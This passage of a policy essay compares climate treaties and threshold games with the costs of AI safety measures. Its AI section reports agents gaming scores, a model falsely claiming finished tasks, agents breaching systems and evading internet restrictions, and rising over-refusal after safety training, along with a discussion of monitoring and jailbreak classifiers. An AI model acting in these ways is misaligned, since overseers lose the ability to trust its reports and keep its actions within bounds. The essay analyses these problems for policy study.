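| 150 | 150 | 64% |
| 100–200 | 150 | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 150 | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 150 | 36% |

Even when players knew the threshold exactly, more than a third of the groups failed to reach 150 tokens, probably because of the higher cost. If everyone pays a fair share of a 100-token threshold, each player keeps 20 tokens, compared with 4 if nobody pays. With a threshold of 150, each keeps only 10, so cooperation is worth 6 tokens to a player instead of 16, and one player who holds back can make the whole group fail. This agrees with Barrett's finding that a known threshold helps less when avoiding the harm is barely worthwhile.

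The warnings made groups pay more in the second half, but the warned groups were not significantly more likely to reach 150 than groups that had faced the uncertain higher threshold from the start. The warned groups had already spent five rounds aiming for a lower target.

With the lower threshold, however, uncertainty did not significantly reduce what groups paid, which Hurlstone and colleagues attribute to a narrower range of uncertainty than in earlier games of the same kind. Groups can also overcome uncertainty by negotiating well. In *Climate Negotiations in the Lab* (Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer, 2018), players facing an uncertain threshold voted on a complete list of who would pay what. The vote had to be unanimous and was not binding, yet groups often agreed on the best total and mostly paid it. Perhaps a joint list leaves less room for each player to hope that someone else will pay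 more. The Kyoto Protocol contained such a list, but only for industrialised countries, and under the Paris Agreement each country writes its own pledge.

### Losses that players can see

The legibility explanation also predicts that people will do more once they have suffered some of the harm. Milinski and Innocenti tested this with 540 students in Nottingham in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*. Each of 90 groups of six needed £120 to avoid a 90% chance of losing everything. A third of the groups played the ordinary game. The others also had targets in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8, and if they missed one, a simulated climate disaster cost every player money. Each disaster cost £1 in some of these groups, while in others the cost rose from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16.

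Avoiding these disasters cost nothing extra, since the payments also counted towards the final target. Even so, 21 of the 30 groups with constant losses and 18 of the 30 with rising losses missed at least one interim target. Players paid more when a disaster was due and less afterwards, much as extreme weather affects public opinion only briefly. The groups that faced disasters reached the final target about as often as those that did not.

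The explanation seems to be the mix of players in each group. About a third of the players paid less than their fair share of £20. Their number and payments hardly differed between the three versions, so the losses did not change their behaviour. Other players usually made up the difference, and groups tended to fail when they contained too many low payers.

Milinski and Innocenti labelled the low payers extortioners only afterwards, based on each player's total payments. A student who paid £18 is in the same category as one who paid nothing, and some low payers may have misjudged the game rather than exploited anyone. The rising losses also took money that groups needed for the final target, so they made success harder as well as more urgent. The constant losses of £1 avoid that problem but may have been too small to frighten anyone.

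### What students playing for small sums can show about states

Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies of climate games. Of these, 92 used only students, and about half of the games had fewer than 200 participants. The review, which has not yet been peer reviewed, lists several ways the games differ from climate policy. Most games begin with strangers who have no history of cooperation or broken promises. Players usually give money to a fund, whereas governments must stop people doing things that are profitable or pleasant. In most threshold games a group either succeeds or fails completely, while climate damage is already occurring and will vary by place and decade.

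Good behaviour in a game may not predict good behaviour outside it. Martin and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this, after comparing how people played with how much they later gave to buy carbon credits. They still think threshold games fit treaty negotiations fairly well, and better than they fit everyday decisions about travel or food.

A student also decides alone, with money the experimenter has just provided. A minister answers to voters and to companies that would lose from emissions cuts, and most of the benefit may come after the minister has left office. Nearly all these games therefore leave out distributive conflict. States also have some advantages over the students, because they can negotiate for years, pay one another and write penalties into a treaty.

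Unlike governments, the players in these games also all accept that the threshold exists and that contributions will prevent the loss, because the experimenter says so and nobody profits from disputing it. The games can therefore test what people do when the harm is clear, but not how much they would do if it were obscure. Even when it is clear, many groups fail to prevent the loss if the threshold's location is uncertain or avoiding it is expensive.

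The percentages are not reliable estimates for states. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether giving up half or three quarters of one's tokens resembles the cost of staying below 2°C or 1.5°C. The direction of the results is more reliable. Students in Germany, people at an Australian university and adults recruited online all found it easier to avoid a known threshold than a very uncertain one, and the incentives behind that difference don't depend on the players being students.

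### The size of the harm and the location of the threshold

Legibility includes agreement on how large a harm is, which in these games means both how much people stand to lose and at what point they will lose it. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula lets us compare the two. In the version where the threshold lies between 100 and 200, self-interested players would be willing to do their full share after any one of these changes.

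| Change | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower range for the threshold | 100 chips | 15.8 chips |
| Larger loss for each player | €15 | €95 |
| Cheaper expensive chips | €1 | €0.20 |

Knowing that the harm is large helps, because players can cooperate under more uncertainty when they have more to lose. If each stood to lose €30 instead of €15, they could in theory cooperate with a threshold range of up to about 32 chips, which covers both of the middle ranges at which every group in Magdeburg failed. But with a wide range, the loss would have to be more than six times as large. If harm grows steadily and has no threshold, as in the treaty model, clearer knowledge of its size makes every country do more but doesn't bring more countries into the treaty.

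Knowing where the threshold lies can help cooperation more, because it turns free-riding into a coordination problem, provided that countries can afford to stay below the threshold. But scientists may not be able to locate the threshold in time. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets become unstable at some concentration of carbon dioxide between 350 and 550 parts per million, a range the world has already entered. Signs of an approaching threshold may be false or never appear, and those that do appear tend to come late, when countries have few options left.

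The Paris temperature limits cannot substitute for a known threshold. Scientists do not claim that catastrophe begins at exactly 1.5°C or 2°C, and a government that expects to miss a limit can argue for a new one. UNEP has already replaced its older 1.5°C benchmark with a looser one. In the laboratory, by contrast, a group that fell one chip short lost its money. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that while the real threshold remains so uncertain, countries will need to create their own penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

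## Climate policy as harm grew clearer and clean energy cheaper

Since 1990 scientists have become certain that people are warming the planet, and the price of solar power has fallen by more than 90%. If unclear harm was the main obstacle to strong climate treaties, countries should have promised deeper cuts as scientists became more certain. If cost was the main obstacle, emissions should have slowed only once clean energy became cheap, and mostly in the industries where it did.

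### What scientists knew at each treaty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments and has published six main assessments. McSweeney's *IPCC* (2021) describes how the assessments' wording on the human role in causing climate change has changed.

| Assessment | Finding on human causation | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Humans are "capable of" warming the planet | 1992 convention, no binding targets |
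| 1995 | Evidence "suggests a discernible human influence" | 1997 Kyoto Protocol, binding targets for industrialised states |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most recent warming (at least 66%) | The United States rejected Kyoto |
| 2007 | "Very likely" (at least 90%) | No binding treaty at Copenhagen in 2009, new Kyoto targets for some industrialised states in 2012 |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" that humans were the main cause (at least 95%) | 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target |
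| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet | New pledges that fall far short of the Paris goals |

The IPCC (2007) acknowledged that its first assessment contained little observational evidence of human influence on the climate. The assessment's scientists thought unequivocal detection was "not likely for a decade or more", according to Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021). Governments first agreed to binding emissions targets in 1997, when the panel's wording was still very cautious. Some industrialised states accepted new binding targets in 2012, for the years to 2020. But the Paris Agreement of 2015 did not bind countries to meet their targets, although the panel was by then at least 95% sure that humans were the main cause of warming.

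Kyoto set targets for fewer than forty countries, while almost every country has made a pledge under Paris. So the treaties came to cover more countries as the science improved, but certainty about the cause of warming did not produce firmer commitments.

Governments also cannot easily claim to be unaware of the harm, because their delegates approve each summary line by line. In 2021 Luxembourg proposed the word "unequivocal", and Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it. Saudi Arabia accepted a compromise after a small edit, and the headline statement passed.

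The science has become clearer on some points but less certain on others. The panel narrowed its likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C in 2013 to 2.5–4°C in 2021. Over the same period it became less sure about one possible threshold, the collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water to Europe. In 2013 it called a collapse this century very unlikely, meaning a chance of at most 10%. In 2021 it gave no probability and had only "medium confidence" that no abrupt collapse would occur before 2100. In the laboratory games, players did especially badly when they did not know the odds.

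### Tracing a heatwave to emissions

For years scientists said only that global warming made extreme weather more common. Event attribution lets them estimate how much warming changed the odds of a particular heatwave or flood. They use climate models and weather records to estimate the yearly chance of such an event in today's climate, *p*₁, and in a climate without human emissions, *p*₀. The ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ shows how many times more likely human emissions have made the event. If a heatwave that once came every hundred years now comes every twenty, the ratio is 5, and four in five such heatwaves would not have happened without the emissions.

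In 2004 Peter Stott and colleagues published the first well-known study of this kind, estimating that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003. By 2021 scientists could publish a result within days, and they found that the heatwave in western North America that June would have been virtually impossible without climate change. According to the panel's 2021 assessment, new techniques have increased confidence in such findings (Chen, Rojas and colleagues, in *Chapter 1*).

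Warming itself has also become easier to detect. Chen and colleagues report that temperatures have risen beyond their natural range of variation over virtually all land. The change stands out most in the tropics because temperatures there vary little from year to year, even though the tropics have warmed less than most places. Many of the countries where warming is easiest to detect have done little to cause it.

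Attribution makes it much easier to connect a disaster to its cause. But Cologna and colleagues' experiment showed that persuading people of that link does little to increase their support for climate policy.

### How much each tonne harms the United States

Economists measure the harm as the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do over the coming decades and centuries. A country's own benefit from avoiding that tonne is the part of the damage that the country would have suffered.

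Most researchers have estimated the damage by comparing warm and cool years within each country. Output is usually only slightly lower in a warm year, which implies that a permanent 1°C of warming would cost the world 1–3% of its output. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, looked instead at years when the whole planet was unusually warm, for example because of El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific. After a 1°C jump in global temperature, world output per head fell by as much as 14% (95% confidence interval 6% to 22%), reaching its low point six years later. From this they calculated that a permanent 1°C rise would cost the world more than 20% of its output.

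Bilal and Känzig argue that the older method misses most of the harm because droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on conditions across the planet, especially in the oceans. The older studies also subtract whatever happens to all countries in the same year, which removes the effect that Bilal and Känzig wanted to measure. Extreme heat, drought, wind and rain accounted for about half of the effect they found.

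In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) then asked how far the United States should cut its emissions if it considered only its own interest. They compared the harm each tonne of emissions does to Americans with the cost of avoiding it, using a cost curve from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group.

| Method of estimating damage | Harm to the US per tonne | Share of the US economy worth decarbonising by 2050 |
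|---|---|---|
| No damage counted | $0 | 23% |
| Warm years in one country | $22 | 30% |
| Warm years worldwide | $226 | 86% |

The first row shows that some clean electricity and transport already pays for itself even if warming does no harm. For the European Union, the new method gives $216 a tonne and an 84% cut.

Bilal and Känzig put the worldwide damage at $1,367 a tonne, of which the United States would still bear only about a sixth. Under Nordhaus's rule, it would set its carbon price at about a sixth of the efficient level. But most emissions cuts cost much less than the full damage, so they are worthwhile even at that price, as in the ten-country model when abatement had a limit.

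Smaller countries would still need a treaty. Bilal and Känzig used a benefit of $182 a tonne for the United States, discounted because the cuts happen gradually until 2050. A country that suffered a tenth as much harm and faced the same costs would stop cutting emissions at about 30%.

If these estimates are right, hard-to-see harm becomes a much stronger explanation for the largest economies. The United States would have been rejecting emissions cuts that served its own interest, because it could not see what it was losing. Bilal and Känzig calculate that world output per head would be more than 20% higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. They think nobody noticed the loss because it built up too gradually to stand out from ordinary economic ups and downs.

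### Disputes over the damage

Other economists doubt that so few warm years can support such a large conclusion. The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs* points out that El Niño coincided with the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s and the Asian financial crisis of the 1990s, so the method may count financial damage as climate damage. Bilal and Känzig do adjust for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and find a similar effect in data from 43 countries going back to 1860.

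In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) go further and argue that no method can reliably measure the damage from historical data. Curtin objects that Bilal and Känzig must assume a tenth of a degree of warming does the same harm whether it comes from El Niño or greenhouse gases. He adds that their results for the period since 1960 are sensitive to El Niño, and that the longer dataset omits many of the countries most sensitive to the climate. Bilal and Känzig, however, report similar estimates when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions.

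The lower estimates are not necessarily more reliable. When Curtin and Burgess removed six of the more than 6,000 observations in an influential 2015 study, its estimated effect shrank by about a quarter. Some of the observations that most affected the estimate came from catastrophes such as the Rwandan genocide, which happened to fall in a hot year.

Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025), EPA economists writing in their own names, ran the conventional studies with the same assumptions about growth, emissions and warming. Their paper, *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, puts the harm to the United States at $10–65 a tonne, or $46–99 when deaths from extreme temperatures and wildfire smoke are included. It leaves out Bilal and Känzig's work because their method makes it harder to rule out the effects of other events that happened at the same time.

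Bilal and Känzig describe their cost curve as nearly a straight line. If it is, a benefit of $46 to $99 would justify cutting American emissions by very roughly 35% to 60%. The United States may therefore have good reason to cut emissions a lot by itself even if the most alarming estimate is wrong, though not enough to make a treaty unnecessary.

Another prominent estimate of climate damage did not survive scrutiny. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. It projected damage of $38 trillion a year by 2049, and central banks used the results in their climate scenarios. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that critics had found faulty data for Uzbekistan, which inflated the long-run estimate to about three times the size of similar earlier ones. Another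 critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the study understated its uncertainty and that the results were not statistically significant once this was corrected.

The three scientists retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), Nature had decided that their changes were too large for a correction, and the scientists planned to submit a new version for review. Their revised analysis lowered the expected loss of income after 26 years only from 19% to 17%, but widened the margin of error. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objections.

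More than thirty years after the first climate treaty, estimates of harm to the United States still run from $10 to $226 a tonne. Governments now know what causes the harm but still have no agreed estimate of its size, so the IPCC's growing certainty tests only part of the explanation that climate treaties are weak because the harm is hard to see.

### What people say they would pay

The economist Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. They found that 89% wanted their government to do more about climate change and 69% would give 1% of their household income every month to fight it. People guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would give that much.

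If the whole world spent 1% of its output on emissions cuts at $80 a tonne, an average cost that Bilal and Känzig cite, it could avoid about 14 billion tonnes a year, or about a quarter of the world's emissions in 2025. This estimate is on the high side, because household income is smaller than output and further cuts cost more once the cheapest are made.

Nobody in the survey had to pay anything, and few people in Cologna and colleagues' survey strongly supported a carbon tax. Still, concern seems to matter, since Melnick found that countries adopted stricter climate policies when more of their people considered climate change an important issue. The legibility explanation predicts this, though climate policies may also lead people to take climate change more seriously.

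### Cheap power in countries with no duty to cut

Clean power remained expensive for about twenty years while the science grew firmer, and then its price fell sharply. Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90% and that of onshore wind by about 70%, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Large batteries, which store power for when the sun is down, became more than 90% cheaper. In the first half of 2025, renewable sources produced more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time, according to Ember, an energy think tank.

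China had no target under Kyoto. Under Paris it promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030. It passed that figure in July 2024, six years early, so it probably did not give up much by making the promise. China installed more than 300 gigawatts of solar in 2025, and its carbon dioxide emissions were roughly flat that year. But it also began building more coal power in 2024 than in any year since 2015, so some of the clean power has met new demand instead of replacing coal.

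Pakistan shows how quickly a poorer country can adopt solar power without much help from a treaty. It imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, when its whole grid had less than 50 gigawatts of capacity. Households, farmers and factories bought most of them because grid power was expensive and unreliable and Chinese panels had become very cheap. They had reason to buy panels even if they didn't care about the climate or other countries weren't doing their share. The government responded in 2025 by taxing imported panels, partly because when customers leave the grid, those who remain have to pay its fixed costs.

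The United States never ratified Kyoto, yet its carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell by about a fifth between 2005 and 2024, mainly because cheap natural gas replaced coal. Its emissions rose again in 2025 as power stations burned more coal.

These cases fall in the range of the ten-country example where each country gains by acting alone. A treaty adds little in that range, so the weakness of the Paris Agreement isn't evidence that cheap technology failed. These cases also don't show that governments were free-riding before prices fell, because someone who buys a solar panel to save money would buy it whether their government had been waiting for others to act or had never cared about the climate.

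World emissions have grown more slowly since 2016. This fits the fall in clean energy prices better than the change in the IPCC's wording, which had already reached "very likely" in 2007. But China's economy also grew more slowly after 2015, and emissions have still not begun the steep fall that the Paris goals require.

### Steel, cement and aviation

Comparing industries is a better way than comparing years to test whether clearer evidence of harm is enough to slow emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a power station or a cement kiln, and scientists are equally sure that it does. If clearer evidence were enough, emissions should have slowed in both industries. The cost of avoiding emissions, however, differs between the two.

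Steel and cement together produce around 15% of the world's carbon dioxide, and aviation another 2–3%. Most steelmakers use coal to strip the oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen can do the same job, but clean hydrogen is expensive. In June 2025 the steelmaker ArcelorMittal dropped plans to convert two German plants, giving up €1.3 billion in subsidies. More than half of cement's emissions come from the limestone itself as it heats up, so clean electricity can't remove them. Fuels made from waste or plants can replace ordinary jet fuel, but they cost at least twice as much and made up less than 1% of the fuel airlines used in 2025.

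Governments have been slow to force these industries to change. In 2016 they agreed on a scheme for international flights that lets airlines pay for emissions cuts elsewhere instead of making their own. The European Union has gone further by setting a carbon price and requiring a minimum share of cleaner jet fuel, and it has had to protect its steel and cement makers with the border charge.

These industries differ from electricity in more than cost. Coal power stations produce smoke that people nearby can see and breathe, which gives governments a local reason to close them. Steelmakers compete across borders, so a government that acts alone may lose its steel industry as well as pay for the cuts. But most cement is used in the country that makes it, and cement has been slow to change too, which suggests that the cost of the technology is the larger obstacle.

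### Who paid for the price falls

Climate policy helped make solar power cheap. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years and charged the cost to other electricity customers. Greens in the governing coalition had pushed for the law because they were concerned about the climate and opposed nuclear power. Chinese companies built factories to supply the German market and others like it, with plenty of help from their government.

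The price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, the price is about a tenth of what it was (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). German customers paid for some of the early doublings, when panels were expensive, and buyers in Pakistan now pay less as a result. Germany thus supplied a public good that a purely self-interested country would mostly have left to others.

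Public concern therefore lowered emissions partly by lowering costs, so cost alone can't explain the results. Subsidies also still matter. China installed 93 gigawatts of solar in May 2025, just before it stopped guaranteeing prices for new projects, and only about 14 gigawatts in June.

Treaties may have helped in the same indirect way. Kyoto gave European governments a reason to support wind and solar power while both were still expensive. If the treaties made clean energy cheaper for everyone, emissions would have fallen in countries both with and without commitments. The study that compared those two groups would then have missed the effect.

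## What safety costs AI developers and states

Pakistani households bought solar panels to save money, while steelmakers kept burning coal because the cleaner process cost more. AI developers face both incentives. Some safety measures improve a product enough to pay for themselves, but others mostly benefit people outside the company. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that companies may therefore provide too little safety.

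Developers and states give up money, capability or time to adopt a safety measure. As in the ten-country example, a developer will adopt a measure alone if its own benefit exceeds what it gives up.

| Measure | Safety cost | What the developer gains | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training and testing | From nothing to 31 points on reasoning tests, and some harmless requests refused | A more reliable product | Replacing CFCs |
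| Security and monitoring | From about 1% to 20% of the computing power used to run a model | Protection against theft, misuse and escapes | Between the two |
| Delayed release or paused training | Weeks or months of sales and research | Less risk of a damaging accident | Modest emissions cuts |
| Limits on computing power, or a halt | The most capable models | Little, unless rivals stop too | Deep emissions cuts |

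### How much capability safety training takes away

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of its skills. Researchers call any resulting loss of skill the alignment tax or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues.

Safety training can make a model much less capable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer replies. In one version the replies contained long reasoning, and in the other they were almost immediate refusals.

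| | Correct answers on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After training with immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The reasoning model had been built from an ordinary model that scored 40.8%, and the safest version reasoned worse than that. But the extra training was deliberately simple. It covered only safety, so the model had no chance to keep up its other skills. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the sacrifice was in capability.

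More careful methods lose much less. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have effectively eliminated the tax by training on safety and reasoning problems together. Each kind of problem calls for a small change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Let *s* be the change that most improves safety and *r* the change that most improves reasoning. The two conflict when their inner product, *s*·*r*, is negative. The method then replaces *s* with

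*s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*

which removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. Suppose a model has only two parameters, with *r* = (1, 0) and *s* = (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so the corrected change is (0, 2). The model becomes safer four fifths as fast as before, without losing any reasoning ability. This guarantee is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the skills included in the training.

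In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93, while the average score for mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. In a model twice that size, the safety score rose from 66 to 94, and the average for the other skills rose from 73.4 to 73.8.

Safety training also led to unnecessary refusals. Before it, the smaller of those two models refused 4.7% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. Afterwards it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if the training included examples of such requests. Most users rarely make these requests, but a doctor or a security researcher may make them every day.

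Researchers disagree about whether safety training always makes a model less useful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The later results support the second approach. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds artificial text to the data a model is first trained on, reports only a marginal effect on capability and argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax.

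### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Much of the remaining cost of safety training is skilled researchers' time, and AI may soon make that cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is made by Anthropic, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with the company.

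Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and used the score to choose what to try next. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the small model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

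For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The conditions favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cost far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips for training.

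The same approach worked on a much stronger model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a way to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model than itself, using about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training before Sonnet 5 began.

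Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their capability check covered only three kinds of skill, and it could miss small losses because it rejected a method only when the loss was statistically clear. Agents also need a test to optimize against, and no tests exist for failures that nobody has noticed yet. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

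Developers have a commercial reason to fix many of these ten failures. Customers don't want an assistant that invents facts, leaks private information or obeys a stranger's hidden instructions. But they may never notice that a model would seek power in unusual circumstances. Jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests, mainly endanger other people. Cheap methods therefore matter most for failures like these, because developers have less commercial reason to fix them.

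### The cost of security and monitoring

Each model is trained once, but safeguards that run alongside it add to the cost of every use. Anthropic screens requests and answers with classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, collects the company's published figures. The first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but running the model took 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic estimates that the next version adds roughly 1% to the cost, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use.

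The price of solar panels has fallen in a similar way, but not every safeguard has become so cheap. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared defences and found that those using long instructions or checking a request several times added the most to running costs.

OpenAI is paying much more to monitor its models for misbehaviour. It wants an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, this will take roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company that spends $1 billion a year running its models would spend about $200 million on this monitoring, compared with $10 million on classifiers that use 1%. It would get part of that money back if monitoring caught an agent before it damaged the company's own systems or a customer's.

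These percentages do not measure developers' total spending on safety, which companies do not routinely publish. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory classed about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 as safety research, but articles are a poor guide to company budgets. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team a year later, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received that much.

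If developers spend a small share of their budgets on safety, that could mean that safety is cheap or that they are neglecting it. A large share would be just as hard to interpret, because testing and monitoring also improve the product.

### Pauses, delays and a withdrawn pledge

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused some training for two weeks, including part of the training of its next major model, Astra, and did not restart a larger run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Another reason was early evidence suggesting that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's rules, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported.

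OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing power used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate does not include the research or sales OpenAI lost during the pause.

Anthropic also slowed down. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest cyber capabilities, and an executive called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

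In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

No treaty required any of this. Both companies had strong reasons to prevent another accident, which could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits and regulation. Their decisions show that a developer may give up weeks of work when its own systems have just caused trouble, but they don't show that it would give up a year to prevent harm that falls mostly on others.

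Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 suggests that a long pause would be much harder. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over competitors. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be no safer. Like a government that worries about foreign competition, it expected to lose a lot by acting alone and doubted that doing so would achieve much.

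Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He wanted an extra year or two, compared with OpenAI's two-week pause.

How much such a delay costs a company depends on whether its rival also delays. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a company's profit grows as its own capability advances and shrinks as its rival's does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of its own progress raises profit at a continuous rate of 50%, and a year of the rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 40%. A company that pauses alone for a year ends with a profit 39% lower than if neither had paused (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). If both pause, each ends only 10% lower (e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90). Most of the cost of pausing alone therefore comes from falling behind the rival, which an agreement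 could prevent.

The public would also wait longer for any medicines or scientific discoveries that better AI could bring. That loss remains even if every company pauses.

### Limits on computing power

States would give up more if they agreed to limit AI development itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate any model trained with more than a certain number of calculations. The thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals would also let only a joint international laboratory build larger models, and one would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations.

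By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The ban would therefore limit training to roughly that scale. Better algorithms would still let developers get more capability from the same computing power, so most of the proposals would revise their thresholds regularly.

Such a limit would burden some countries much more than others. The United States and China would give up commercial and military advantages, and a joint laboratory would also take the most advanced models out of their control. A country with no leading developer would give up much less and gain the same protection from a worldwide catastrophe. But poorer countries could also lose if the rules kept them from using AI for development, a risk that Blomquist and colleagues want safety policy to avoid.

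Scholefield, Martin and Barten favour a conditional treaty. Auditors would examine every model above a threshold, and a network of national safety institutes could pause its development if the risks were unacceptable. This would cost less than a ban if most models passed. But the UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify that a system is safe, so auditors might have to either approve a model they do not fully understand or stop one that would have caused no harm.

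### Whether a safe substitute exists

Under the ozone treaty, companies could replace CFCs without giving up refrigeration, and chemists could test the substitutes before anyone sold them. The equivalent for AI would be a method of building highly capable systems that reliably do what people intend. A weaker model would not be an equivalent substitute, because developers would have to give up capability to make it safer.

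Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that such a method may be close. They think automated alignment training could soon become practical for failures that researchers can already measure. If each generation of AI can cheaply correct the next, as Sonnet 5 partly did with Opus 4.8, developers might never have to choose between safety and capability.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more doubtful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they describe aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as an unsolved problem. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone.

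The argument rests on a difference between capability and alignment research. A developer can measure directly whether a model solves more mathematics problems, but cannot safely put a superhuman model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers must rely on indirect tests and judge how informative they are. If people reward AI systems for research that looks right, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people are worst at spotting. Current models already make misleading claims about their work. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

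They also warn that separate studies may share the same mistake. Suppose officials think there is a 1 in 2 chance that a new model secretly pursues its own aims, and each of ten reassuring papers would halve the odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. If all ten rest on a single assumption and together provide no more evidence than one, it falls only to 1 in 3.

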